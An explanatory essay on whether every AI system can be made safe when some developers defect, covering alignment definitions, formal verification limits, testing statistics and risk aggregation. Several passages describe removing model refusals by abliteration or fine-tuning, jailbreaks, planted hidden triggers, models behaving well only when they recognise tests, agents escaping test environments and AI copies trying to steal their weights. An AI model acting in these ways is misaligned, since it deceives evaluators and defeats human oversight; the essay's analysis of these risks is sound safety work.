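# Can every AI system be made safe when some developers will not cooperate?

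## What would it mean for every AI system to be safe?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Most of the research is about how a developer who wants a safe system can build one. Making every AI system safe is a different problem, because people also build, copy and alter AI in a hurry, without caring what it does, or in order to hurt someone.

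For this problem, a system is safe if it causes no catastrophic harm, whether by pursuing its own aims, by accident or by serving a harmful user. A model that works exactly as designed is therefore unsafe if it helps someone poison a reservoir. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction. The report surveys the science and was written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies.

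### How people make, copy and alter a model

The systems in question are general-purpose models, programs that can write prose and computer code, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Each contains a neural network, which consists of layers of small calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called the model's weights. WYSU (2026), an American radio station, likens them to the knobs and dials of a machine, which is a fair comparison, though a large model has billions of weights and nobody sets them by hand.

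In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights whenever its output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In the next stage, post-training, the developer trains the network further on examples of good answers, or rewards it for outputs that human raters prefer, and also trains it to refuse dangerous requests.

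Training produces a set of files. Anyone who has them can copy them, load them onto suitable chips and run the model. They can also train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. This changes how the model behaves at a small fraction of its original cost. Bengio and colleagues mention a reported figure of about $10,000 for fine-tuning one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, excluding pre-training. Fine-tuning can add a skill, such as legal drafting or a minority language. It can also remove a safeguard, meaning a measure intended to stop a model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully. Another method, "abliteration", edits the weights so that the model no longer refuses requests. Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, lists over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, WYSU reports. These are counts of uploads and don't measure how many people use the models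 or for what.

How much control a developer keeps depends on who holds the weights. When people use ChatGPT or Claude, the weights stay on the company's computers, so the company can filter requests, keep records, close an account, or correct a flaw for everybody at once. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, where the developer cannot monitor its use. A hosting site can take the files down, which stops many casual users, but nobody can recall the copies already made, and a correction reaches only those who choose to install it. Openness also lets poorer laboratories build on work they could never have paid for and outsiders look for flaws. Theft could release a closed model's weights too, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

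In late 2026, the strongest models available to the public come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, and are some months behind. A far larger number of people don't train models from scratch but modify ones that others have published.

### Aligned, friendly, safe

Writers on AI use several words for good behaviour in a machine, and the words come apart in exactly the cases that matter here.

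*Aligned* describes a relation between an AI and the person it works for. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI aligned with an operator H if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". In his example, an assistant buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The assistant is mistaken but still aligned, because the definition depends on what the system is trying to do and not on its knowledge or skill.

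*Friendly* is the older and more ambitious word. It comes from the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and describes a very capable AI that reliably acts for the good of humanity. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky imagines a planet where two factions fight over which side of the road to drive on, each believing that its side leads to fewer accidents. A perfectly friendly traffic controller would send cars to whichever side actually leads to fewer accidents, whatever faction its programmers belong to.

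An AI system can be safe without caring about humanity or being good at giving its user what they want. A model that can only forecast the weather, for example, is safe for almost anybody to use.

Christiano's definition sets no condition on what H may want, so H could be a hostile person. If H wants to shut down a hospital's computers, an AI perfectly aligned with H tries to shut them down, and a more capable AI is more likely to succeed. A badly aligned system might have failed. Perfect alignment with a hostile user therefore makes a capable system more dangerous to everyone else. Companies deal with this by deliberately training their models to follow users only within limits, but a person who holds the weights can try to remove those safeguards.

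The change of term from "friendly" to "aligned" has made it easy to miss the difference between a system that benefits humanity and one that does what its user wants. Yudkowsky's 2001 text, written for what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defined Friendly AI by "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in systems able to make real-world plans. The definition covered outward behaviour and left open how engineers might produce it. Humanity was still the beneficiary when Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Two years later, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a research agenda on systems "aligned with the interests of the operators". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) is about how to create agents that behave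 as their user intends.

It is unclear who coined the newer term. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, traces it from a November 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about "the value alignment problem" to MIRI's staff and then to Christiano. But a contributor to another LessWrong discussion, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, asked Russell about it at an event, and Russell denied coining it.

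People still use both meanings. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes to split them into "aimability", getting an AI to do what its owner intends, whether good or bad, and "goalcraft", choosing goals that lead to good outcomes. It claims that almost all technical alignment work is about aimability. If so, success in that work would give every AI owner, including hostile ones, a more obedient tool. It would still be worth having, because nobody can build a friendly AI without being able to aim it.

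### What counts as a guarantee

People who ask for a guarantee of safety may have any of three things in mind, and they differ a good deal in strength.

A mathematical proof is the strongest assurance of safety. It shows that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. But it holds only for what the specification mentions, so someone must first define "causes no catastrophe" mathematically and model enough of the outside world to give the definition meaning. Soares and Fallenstein give an example of how such a model can leave out something important. Researchers used a search algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have shown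 this solution. Formal verification, the discipline that produces such proofs, has so far had little use in AI products, according to Bengio and colleagues.

A system can also be called safe in a probabilistic sense, meaning that it may fail but the probability is below some bound, such as one in a million for a catastrophe in a year of use. The evidence for such a bound comes from particular conditions, so if somebody fine-tunes the model or connects it to new tools, the bound no longer applies and someone has to establish it again.

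People rely on regulators to enforce the safety of aircraft and nuclear reactors, without proof that an accident is impossible. A regulator demands evidence about the design, licenses the maker and the operator, inspects, investigates accidents, and can take the machine out of service. For AI, the closest equivalent to that evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The regulator's other functions require an institution with power over whoever runs the system.

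The Boeing 737 MAX shows how such an assurance can fail and still be useful. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing more than 300 people, after software acting on a faulty sensor reading pushed the nose down. Regulators had certified the design, but after the crashes they grounded the type worldwide. They could do this because each aircraft had a known operator and location, whereas nobody keeps such a record for the copies of an open-weight model.

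### From one safe system to all of them

For every AI system to be safe, every developer would have to know a safe method, be able to afford it, and use it. It is not enough that some developer can build a safe system, because a single unsafe system from another developer would mean that not all are safe. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that the existence of an effective safeguard today does not ensure safety, because developers differ in which safeguards they adopt and how well they apply them.

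Even among careful developers the numbers work against a universal claim. Suppose that *n* systems each have a probability *p* of failing catastrophically over some period, independently of one another. The probability that at least one of them fails is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of 100 systems has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and those chances are independent, the chance that at least one system does so is about 63 per cent. Real systems share training data and methods, so their failures would not be independent, but the total still cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances. A regulator who wanted to keep the total below 1 per cent could therefore require each of the 100 systems to have a chance below one in ten thousand. This works only if every developer complies. If one more system is added, and its owner intends a catastrophe and has the means to cause it, the total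 is close to 100 per cent however safe the other hundred are.

*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) classifies solutions as local or global. A local solution affects one AI, for example by giving it ethical rules, aligning it, or "boxing" it, which means cutting it off from the outside world. A global solution covers any AI on Earth. The paper argues that a local solution that cannot spread "cannot in itself determine the course of human history", because other AIs may appear with other properties. In 2008, Yudkowsky had sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate for them to work.

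The article describes two ways a local solution could become global. Something outside the AI, such as an international agreement, could carry the solution to all other developers, or the first AI built on it could become the only power in the world. The article groups global solutions into four families: a world with no advanced AI, because governments have banned or otherwise stopped it; one AI that prevents the creation of others; many AIs that police each other; and humans who merge with AI or control it from within. It concerns machines at or above human level, which it describes as possible this century. The danger it attributes to a single exception depends on that level of ability, because others might be able to contain the damage from a weaker system.

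Turchin and colleagues cite nuclear weapons as evidence that later builders may be less careful than the first. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs, wrote a report on whether an explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Later, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb over its own troops, and workers in India dropped explosives while assembling the country's first bomb, though luckily the explosives did not go off. Two examples are weak evidence, and the Manhattan Project had fatal accidents of its own. Still, the American scientists' report on the atmosphere did not make Soviet or Indian work any safer.

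### Careful, hurried, indifferent and hostile developers

Those who build or alter AI differ in what would make them act safely, so it helps to tell them apart.

Careful developers test a model before release and change their plans if the results worry them. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out, from their tests, that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. It is debatable whether they should have released the models at all, but they did test for the danger and act on the results.

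Some developers want their systems to be safe but skimp on safety work because they are in a hurry. For example, a company might plan eight weeks of safety tests, then learn that a rival will launch the following Monday. It runs only the quickest third of the tests and releases its model the day before the rival does. Nobody at the company wishes anyone harm, and most of the staff would have preferred to take the full eight weeks.

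An indifferent developer leaves responsibility for the consequences to its customers. Gizmodo's *While AI industry frets over safeguards one company is building a model* describes a possible example, a Palo Alto start-up called Abliteration, named after a technique for removing a model's refusals. It advertises AI that "doesn't say no" and recommends its latest model for offensive hacking work that other models refuse. The case is not clear-cut, because security testers, who attack systems with the owners' permission to find weak points, have legitimate reasons to want such a tool. A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result for anyone to download would be a clearer example.

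Hostile developers and users intend to cause harm. According to Bengio and colleagues, security analyses by AI companies indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyberattacks. Such groups can also fine-tune open-weight models specifically for these attacks.

Researchers use the game theory term *defector* for anyone who does not follow the safety practices that others follow. People may defect because they are rushed, indifferent or hostile, and the same remedy will not work on all of them. A rushed company might gladly slow down if its rivals had to as well, and the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to make an indifferent one comply. Neither measure is likely to deter someone who is planning an attack.

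A model can also end up with a different kind of developer from the one who made it. Abliteration built its product on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Gizmodo reports that Z.ai had released the model only the month before, and that Abliteration's version lacked many of the usual safeguards.

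## Can anyone guarantee that a single AI system is safe?

No developer can currently guarantee that a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models) will not cause a catastrophe. This is true even of a developer that wants its model to be safe, has ample time and money to work on safety, and has no rivals. Some researchers think such a guarantee is impossible in principle. Others think engineers could give one for systems designed so that their safety can be proved, but nobody has yet built a general-purpose AI of that kind.

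### What computability theory rules out

The case for impossibility starts from the halting problem, which is to find a method that can tell, for every computer program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. Suppose somebody had written a perfect predictor. A programmer could then write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses the predictor to find out whether that program would halt when run on its own code. G then does the opposite, looping for ever if the prediction is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs for ever". When G is run on its own code, it does the opposite of the prediction about itself, so the predictor cannot be perfect.

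In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost any question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no method can decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. This applies to never printing the letter X and to never harming anyone, but not to facts about the code itself, such as its length.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. They assume a precise definition of harm and a procedure that correctly reports whether any given program will harm humans. They take an arbitrary program T and write a new program that runs T in isolation and then performs a harmful act. The new program does harm only if T halts, so the procedure for detecting harm would solve the halting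 problem, which is impossible.

So far the argument is about all programs taken together. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Checking the machine would then mean checking every program it might run. They accept that approximate checks are possible, with an error rate that can be made as small as one likes but never zero.

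*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), objects to that last step. It gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Anyone can predict what this program will do, despite Rice's result about programs in general. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. A developer needs to check only its own program, and can design it not to run arbitrary code. The objection seems right, because being able to run any program does not mean running them all. A person with pencil and paper could also run any program. CSER concedes that a complex AI may still be very hard to predict in practice.

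The theorem is a bigger problem for someone who has to judge other people's programs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who reads each program's code and must keep out any that would ever open a certain safe. Watching a program run will eventually expose every violation, but no method can clear every harmless program. For example, a program could check each even number from 4 upwards and open the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has proved it, so the gatekeeper cannot certify the program.

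If the rule applies only to a program's first million steps, the gatekeeper can check the program by running it for a million steps. But Pérez-Acle proves that, for some programs, a checker that is always right must take about as long as the limit. Simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggested that these hard cases seldom arise by chance. A willing developer can avoid writing them, but a hostile one can write them deliberately. The gatekeeper's best defence is to refuse any program that comes without a proof that it follows the rule, though this also turns away some harmless programs.

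### Building systems that people can check

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI. They conclude that developers should build systems from parts that provably behave well, using operations that provably preserve that behaviour. They would also require every system to halt after a limited number of steps.

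A simple neural network always halts, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input. If the input is L bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and checking the output for every one is possible in principle but not in practice. An input of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text, has some 10³⁰¹ possibilities, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output with a second program, the "judge". If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless stock answer instead. The filtered system then provably never gives an answer that the judge would reject. The remaining difficulty is writing the judge. A judge that checks whether a number lies between 0 and 1 is easy to write, but one that recognises whether code would help somebody sabotage a power station is much harder.

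It is harder to guarantee the safety of agents, which carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, a preprint of the same work by Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), points out that such a loop may never halt, and that judging single outputs is not enough to judge the agent as a whole. Capping the number of steps would ensure that the agent halts, which makes it possible to check whether it is aligned but does not ensure that it is. The preprint also notes that the same method can produce a provably *misaligned* system, so a hostile developer could use it too.

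Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, answers Melo and colleagues directly. Someone can certify a finite system that halts, but if the system then modifies itself, the certificate describes a program that no longer exists. No general method can determine from the old certificate whether the new version is safe, so each new version needs its own. Using a second AI as a supervisor does not help, because a supervisor able to audit a fully general AI would be just as hard to certify. This result, too, is about arbitrary modifications. A developer could permit only modifications that come with a new proof, though Gumbau Mezquita would say that this makes the system less general.

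### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The best-known plan for AI that people can check is "guaranteed safe AI", which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines by three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a certificate that others can check, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The certificate may be a proof covering every case or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

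An insulin pump illustrates what each part has to do. Without a world model, engineers can prove only facts about the pump's commands, such as that they never exceed a certain dose. Whether that dose is dangerous depends on the patient. The world model would describe how insulin, meals and exercise change blood sugar, and how much patients differ. The specification might require the daily chance of blood sugar falling below a given level to stay under one in a million. The verifier would have to show that the pump's program meets this requirement for every sequence of sensor readings the model allows.

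Engineers already write world models of this kind by hand for aircraft controllers. A model for a chatbot with millions of users would be harder to write because it would have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the system to meet its specification for all of them. A wider range makes the guarantee safer, but fewer useful systems will pass.

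Writing the specification is no easier. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who takes it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

Critics have focused on these two components. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly which threats to worry about. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) points out that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of formal rules, and that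 even if they had one, it would be hard to give software accurate enough data. Dickson advises extreme scepticism about strong guarantees in the near term.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. It can also include its own chance of being wrong. If the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification over *n* steps should meet it in reality with probability at least

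(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, that is 99 per cent over 10,000 steps but only about 37 per cent over a million. Long-running agents would therefore need an extremely accurate world model.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because the AI's knowledge of the world might be spread over billions of weights that no auditor can interpret, and the proposal needs a model that people can inspect.

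*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and describes them as still "challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (February 2026) still presents verifiable world models that an agent learns for itself as a vision, though it cites early results, such as learned models whose error researchers can measure. Specifications can also be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that automatic translation from ordinary language into formal logic usually produces well-formed statements but often gets the meaning wrong, so a verifier can produce a valid proof of the wrong property.

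Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, has funded this research since 2024. Its Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper". According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI to use the programme's tools because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic control.

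In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, its director, Ammann, reports that the agency has moved £18 million from machine learning to verification tools and considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The new emphasis has a good precedent in an earlier American military programme, where verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. But those proofs were about conventional software. Ammann also roughly agrees with the critics about where the weak points are, expecting that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully.

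### Chips that run only proven code

All of this helps developers who want a guarantee, but one proposal would also constrain those who don't. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) starts from the fact that a proof is easy to check even if it is very hard to find. In the 1990s, George Necula proposed "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a machine-readable proof that it obeys certain rules. Tegmark and Omohundro would build the checker into the hardware. Before running a program, a chip would check its proof against a formal specification, and it would not run a program without a valid proof.

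Governments would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to install such checks. A thief with a stolen model, or a hobbyist with an open-weight one, could then not run it on that hardware in a forbidden way, no matter who had written the program or why. Tegmark and Omohundro apply the idea to other equipment too. For example, a terrorist group trying to make and spread a virus would have to supply a proof of safety before using the design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesiser or the drones.

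There are serious obstacles. Somebody has to write the specification, and Tegmark and Omohundro leave the problem of formalising a requirement such as "don't drive humanity extinct" for later and start with easier ones like provable computer security. They also expect that the powerful programs that pass such checks will generally not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover useful methods and rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs attached. Chips that enforced a strict specification today would therefore block every current frontier model, and a specification loose enough to admit those models would do little to rule out a catastrophe.

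Chips already in use have no such checker, and a state that wanted to avoid the rule could try to make its own chips, so the scheme depends on governments being able to control the chip supply. In a comment on Dickson's post, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agrees that the transition to provably safe technology will be very difficult and "may involve great hardship and loss of life". Still, the proposal is the only version of guaranteed safety that does not need the developer's consent.

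### What a million clean tests prove

Without a proof, developers rely on testing. Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 independent trials of a system, drawn from the same conditions as real use, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 in a million. The company can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that. This is a good result for many products, but at that rate a billion uses would still produce about 3,000 failures.

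Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a driver intervening. From this one can conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles. That conclusion is tentative, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still complete the test without a failure 37 per cent of the time. It also assumes that driving conditions stay the same, but human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

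Testing for catastrophes takes far more trials. In the earlier example of 100 systems, each system's chance of causing a catastrophe had to be below one in ten thousand. Showing that by testing alone would take about 30,000 trials without a catastrophe, each covering a whole period of real use in which one could happen. If the period is a year, that means 30,000 system-years. Nobody can wait that long, so developers test for warning signs, such as dangerous skills, and have to infer the risk from them.

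The bound holds only if nobody is looking for the failures. A model that misbehaves on one prompt in a billion will pass a million random tests 99.9 per cent of the time, but an attacker who finds that prompt can use it as often as they like. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before its release, but users found ways round its safety measures within a day. Someone with access to the training process could also plant a hidden trigger that testers would almost certainly miss.

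The calculation is invalid if a system behaves differently when tested. Suppose a model fails in one out of a hundred real uses but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises all million tests, the company will report a failure rate of at most 3 in a million, when the true rate is 10,000 in a million. If another model recognises all but 1,000 of the tests, only the 1,000 it didn't recognise are evidence about real use. Passing all of them shows only that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 1,000, or 3 million failures in a billion uses. The company can't correct its estimate because it doesn't know which tests the model recognised, and running another million tests of the same kind would not help.

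Engineers in other fields have overcome the limits of testing by understanding what they build. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. No comparable theory exists for neural networks. Developers can add redundancy instead. If two filters each missed one dangerous request in a thousand and their errors were independent, together they would miss only one in a million. But filters trained on similar data are likely to miss the same requests.

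### Frontier models in 2026

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that reliable testing before release had become harder because models were more often distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of their test environments. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, but most such measures remain voluntary.

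Monitoring a system during real use avoids some of the problems of testing it beforehand, because it checks what the system actually does. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes monitoring as the only approach in its field that companies have demonstrably put into production. But the guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead, and an agent can do harm through a series of actions that each look harmless. The survey also describes a study of agents handling transactions for customers, in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

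Developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, including in safety evaluations, because the systems produce more work than people can read. The people in charge may then struggle to understand and check that supervision. ARIA's verification programme also relies on AI to write proofs and models that people can check without trusting the AI blindly. Ammann says that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and lists as an open question whether to assume that frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030".

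## How much harm can one unsafe system do among many safe ones?

No developer can guarantee that its own frontier model is safe, and some developers will not try, so unsafe systems will probably exist alongside safer ones. The danger depends on whether the safer systems can contain an unsafe one. If they can, the world might be able to tolerate a few unsafe systems. But if a single unsafe system can cause a catastrophe whatever the others do, every system has to be safe.

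The book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) counts an event as a global catastrophe if it causes about 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, as Baum (2009) notes in a review. Some writers on AI consider much worse events, up to human extinction.

### Everyone, a majority or one capable group

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorts plans for reducing global risks by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even a small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as the voters of a country, to cooperate. A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place to complete a particular task. Yudkowsky considers unanimous strategies impossible and expects majoritarian ones to take decades of work and some luck. He usually finds local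 strategies the most plausible, because raising $100 million is hard but much easier than changing politics worldwide.

Which of these could work for AI depends on what AI turns out to be like. The chapter describes four possibilities:

| What is true of AI | Who has to succeed |
|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe alone, and a majority of friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones. | Most developers |
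| The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe alone, and one friendly AI, together with human institutions, can hold off any number of unfriendly ones. | One group, which need not be first |
| The first AI to pass some threshold of ability can wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly, and can protect humanity from later AIs if it is friendly. | One group, which must be first and succeed on its first attempt |
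| One AI can destroy humanity even if friendly AIs try to prevent it, and no AI can stop people from building more. | Everyone, every time |

If it is enough for most developers to make their AI safe, the world is in roughly the position it was in before nuclear and biological weapons, when people who refused to cooperate could do damage but not on a global scale. Laws could then require researchers to report how they make their AI friendly, or punish those whose AI does harm. Some mistakes would still get through, but humanity would survive them.

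The second possibility needs only one friendly AI, so it looks easier. It also needs human institutions that can tell friendly AIs from unfriendly ones and give the friendly ones power that the institutions could later take back. This would fail if an unfriendly AI recognised tests and behaved well in them.

Yudkowsky thought the third possibility was the most likely, because an AI able to improve itself might suddenly become far more capable. How it would then block its rivals is a separate problem. He also thought it safer to prepare for a sudden jump, because anyone who did so could still switch to persuading a majority if progress turned out to be slow, whereas anyone who wrongly expected slow progress would have no second chance.

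For the fourth possibility, Yudkowsky compares building AIs to dealing cards from a deck. The ace of hearts is a friendly superintelligence and the ace of clubs an unfriendly one. If either ace ended the game, the chance of a good ending would be one half. But here the ace of hearts cannot stop the dealing, so the ace of clubs is certain to turn up by the fifty-second card. Building AIs that deliberately stay below some level of ability doesn't help unless they can stop others from building stronger ones.

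The same reasoning works without a fixed deck. Suppose each new AI has a probability *u* of destroying humanity and a probability *f* of permanently protecting it, and otherwise changes nothing. If people keep building, the probability that destruction comes first is

*u* / (*u* + *f*)

If *u* is 1 per cent and *f* is 4 per cent, the eventual chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If no AI can give permanent protection, *f* is zero and the chance is 100 per cent, however small *u* is. Better safety work then only delays the disaster, unless people stop building or *u* falls towards zero fast enough.

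Yudkowsky treats whether a single defector can cause a global catastrophe as a fact of nature that human decisions can't change. That seems too strong, because the damage an attacker can do also depends on how well other people have prepared, for instance by stockpiling vaccines and fixing flaws in their software.

### Weakest links and best shots

The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew a similar distinction in 1983 for public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped to pay. Suppose the landowners on a low-lying island each build a stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so the island is only as safe as the least careful owner makes it. Defence against a single missile depends instead on the best shot, because if several batteries fire at it, one hit is enough.

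The total benefit from an ordinary public good depends on the sum of people's contributions. For a weakest-link good it depends on the smallest contribution, and for a best-shot good on the largest. Sea walls around an island are a weakest-link good. If four landowners build walls three metres high and the fifth builds one only a metre high, the island has one metre of protection. A careful owner who adds a fourth metre to a three-metre wall wastes money that would have been better spent raising the lowest wall.

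If one unsafe system can destroy everything, AI safety is a weakest-link good. A careful company then achieves little by making its own model ten times safer while a rival's stays as it was, so it should give its methods away and help others use them. If one safe system can protect everybody, AI safety is a best-shot good, and the company should spend its money on its own system. The danger in that case is that everyone leaves the expense to somebody else.

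### What the probabilities add up to

If 100 systems each carry an independent 1 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, the risk that at least one does so is about 63 per cent, by the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1,000 systems, each system's risk must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 to keep the total below 1 per cent. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 300,000 trials without a catastrophe, ten times as many as 100 systems would require for the same total risk.

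The result changes a lot if the failures are not independent. If all 100 systems share the same flaw, so that either all fail or none does, the chance of any failure is 1 per cent, and adding more systems does not change it. If there is instead a 0.5 per cent chance that a shared flaw makes them all fail, and each system also has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing by itself, the chance of at least one failure is about 40 per cent.

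In practice, AI agents are likely to share flaws. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that leading models are so expensive to train that a few similar ones will probably run many agents, which would then have the same weaknesses and biases.

Shared flaws reduce the chance of at least one failure from 63 per cent to 1, but this makes the world safer only if a single failure is catastrophic. Suppose the world can cope with up to nine failures at once, but ten would overwhelm it. When 100 systems fail independently, each with a 1 per cent chance, the chance of ten or more failures is less than one in ten million. When they all fail together, it is still 1 per cent, and no safe systems are left to help.

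*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that extra layers of safeguards likewise add nothing if their errors are perfectly correlated. A mediocre safeguard that fails for different reasons than the existing ones can therefore add more protection than another good one of the same kind.

Estimates of separate risks are hard to combine. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in which each of 24 kinds of risk received at least a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even with pragmatic efforts to reduce it. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71 per cent or more. But the experts were not asked for a joint probability, and according to the paper the outcomes are probably correlated. Some of the risks, such as the centralisation of power, also do not come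 from one system acting alone.

The formula also assumes that nobody learns from one failure before the next. *Safety Cases* (2024) rejects it for the many copies of AI that a single developer runs, because the developer may notice a failed attempt and react. If the company catches one copy trying to steal its own weights, it will watch all similar copies more closely. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding and a 50 per cent chance of being caught, and the company shuts everything down after the first one it catches. The chance that any attempt succeeds is then at most about 2 per cent, however many copies there are. This result depends on one organisation being able to shut down every copy, which nobody can do with an open-weight model. *Safety Cases* also leaves malicious users out of this calculation.

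If others can usually contain a failure, the number to worry about is smaller. Let *q* be the probability that a failure gets past everyone else and becomes a catastrophe. The total risk is then

1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ

If 100 systems each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 per cent. If others can contain 99 out of 100 failures, the chance of at least one uncontained failure falls to about 1 per cent. Containment this effective would reduce the risk as much as making every system a hundred times safer, and it would not need the cooperation of the people who build unsafe ones.

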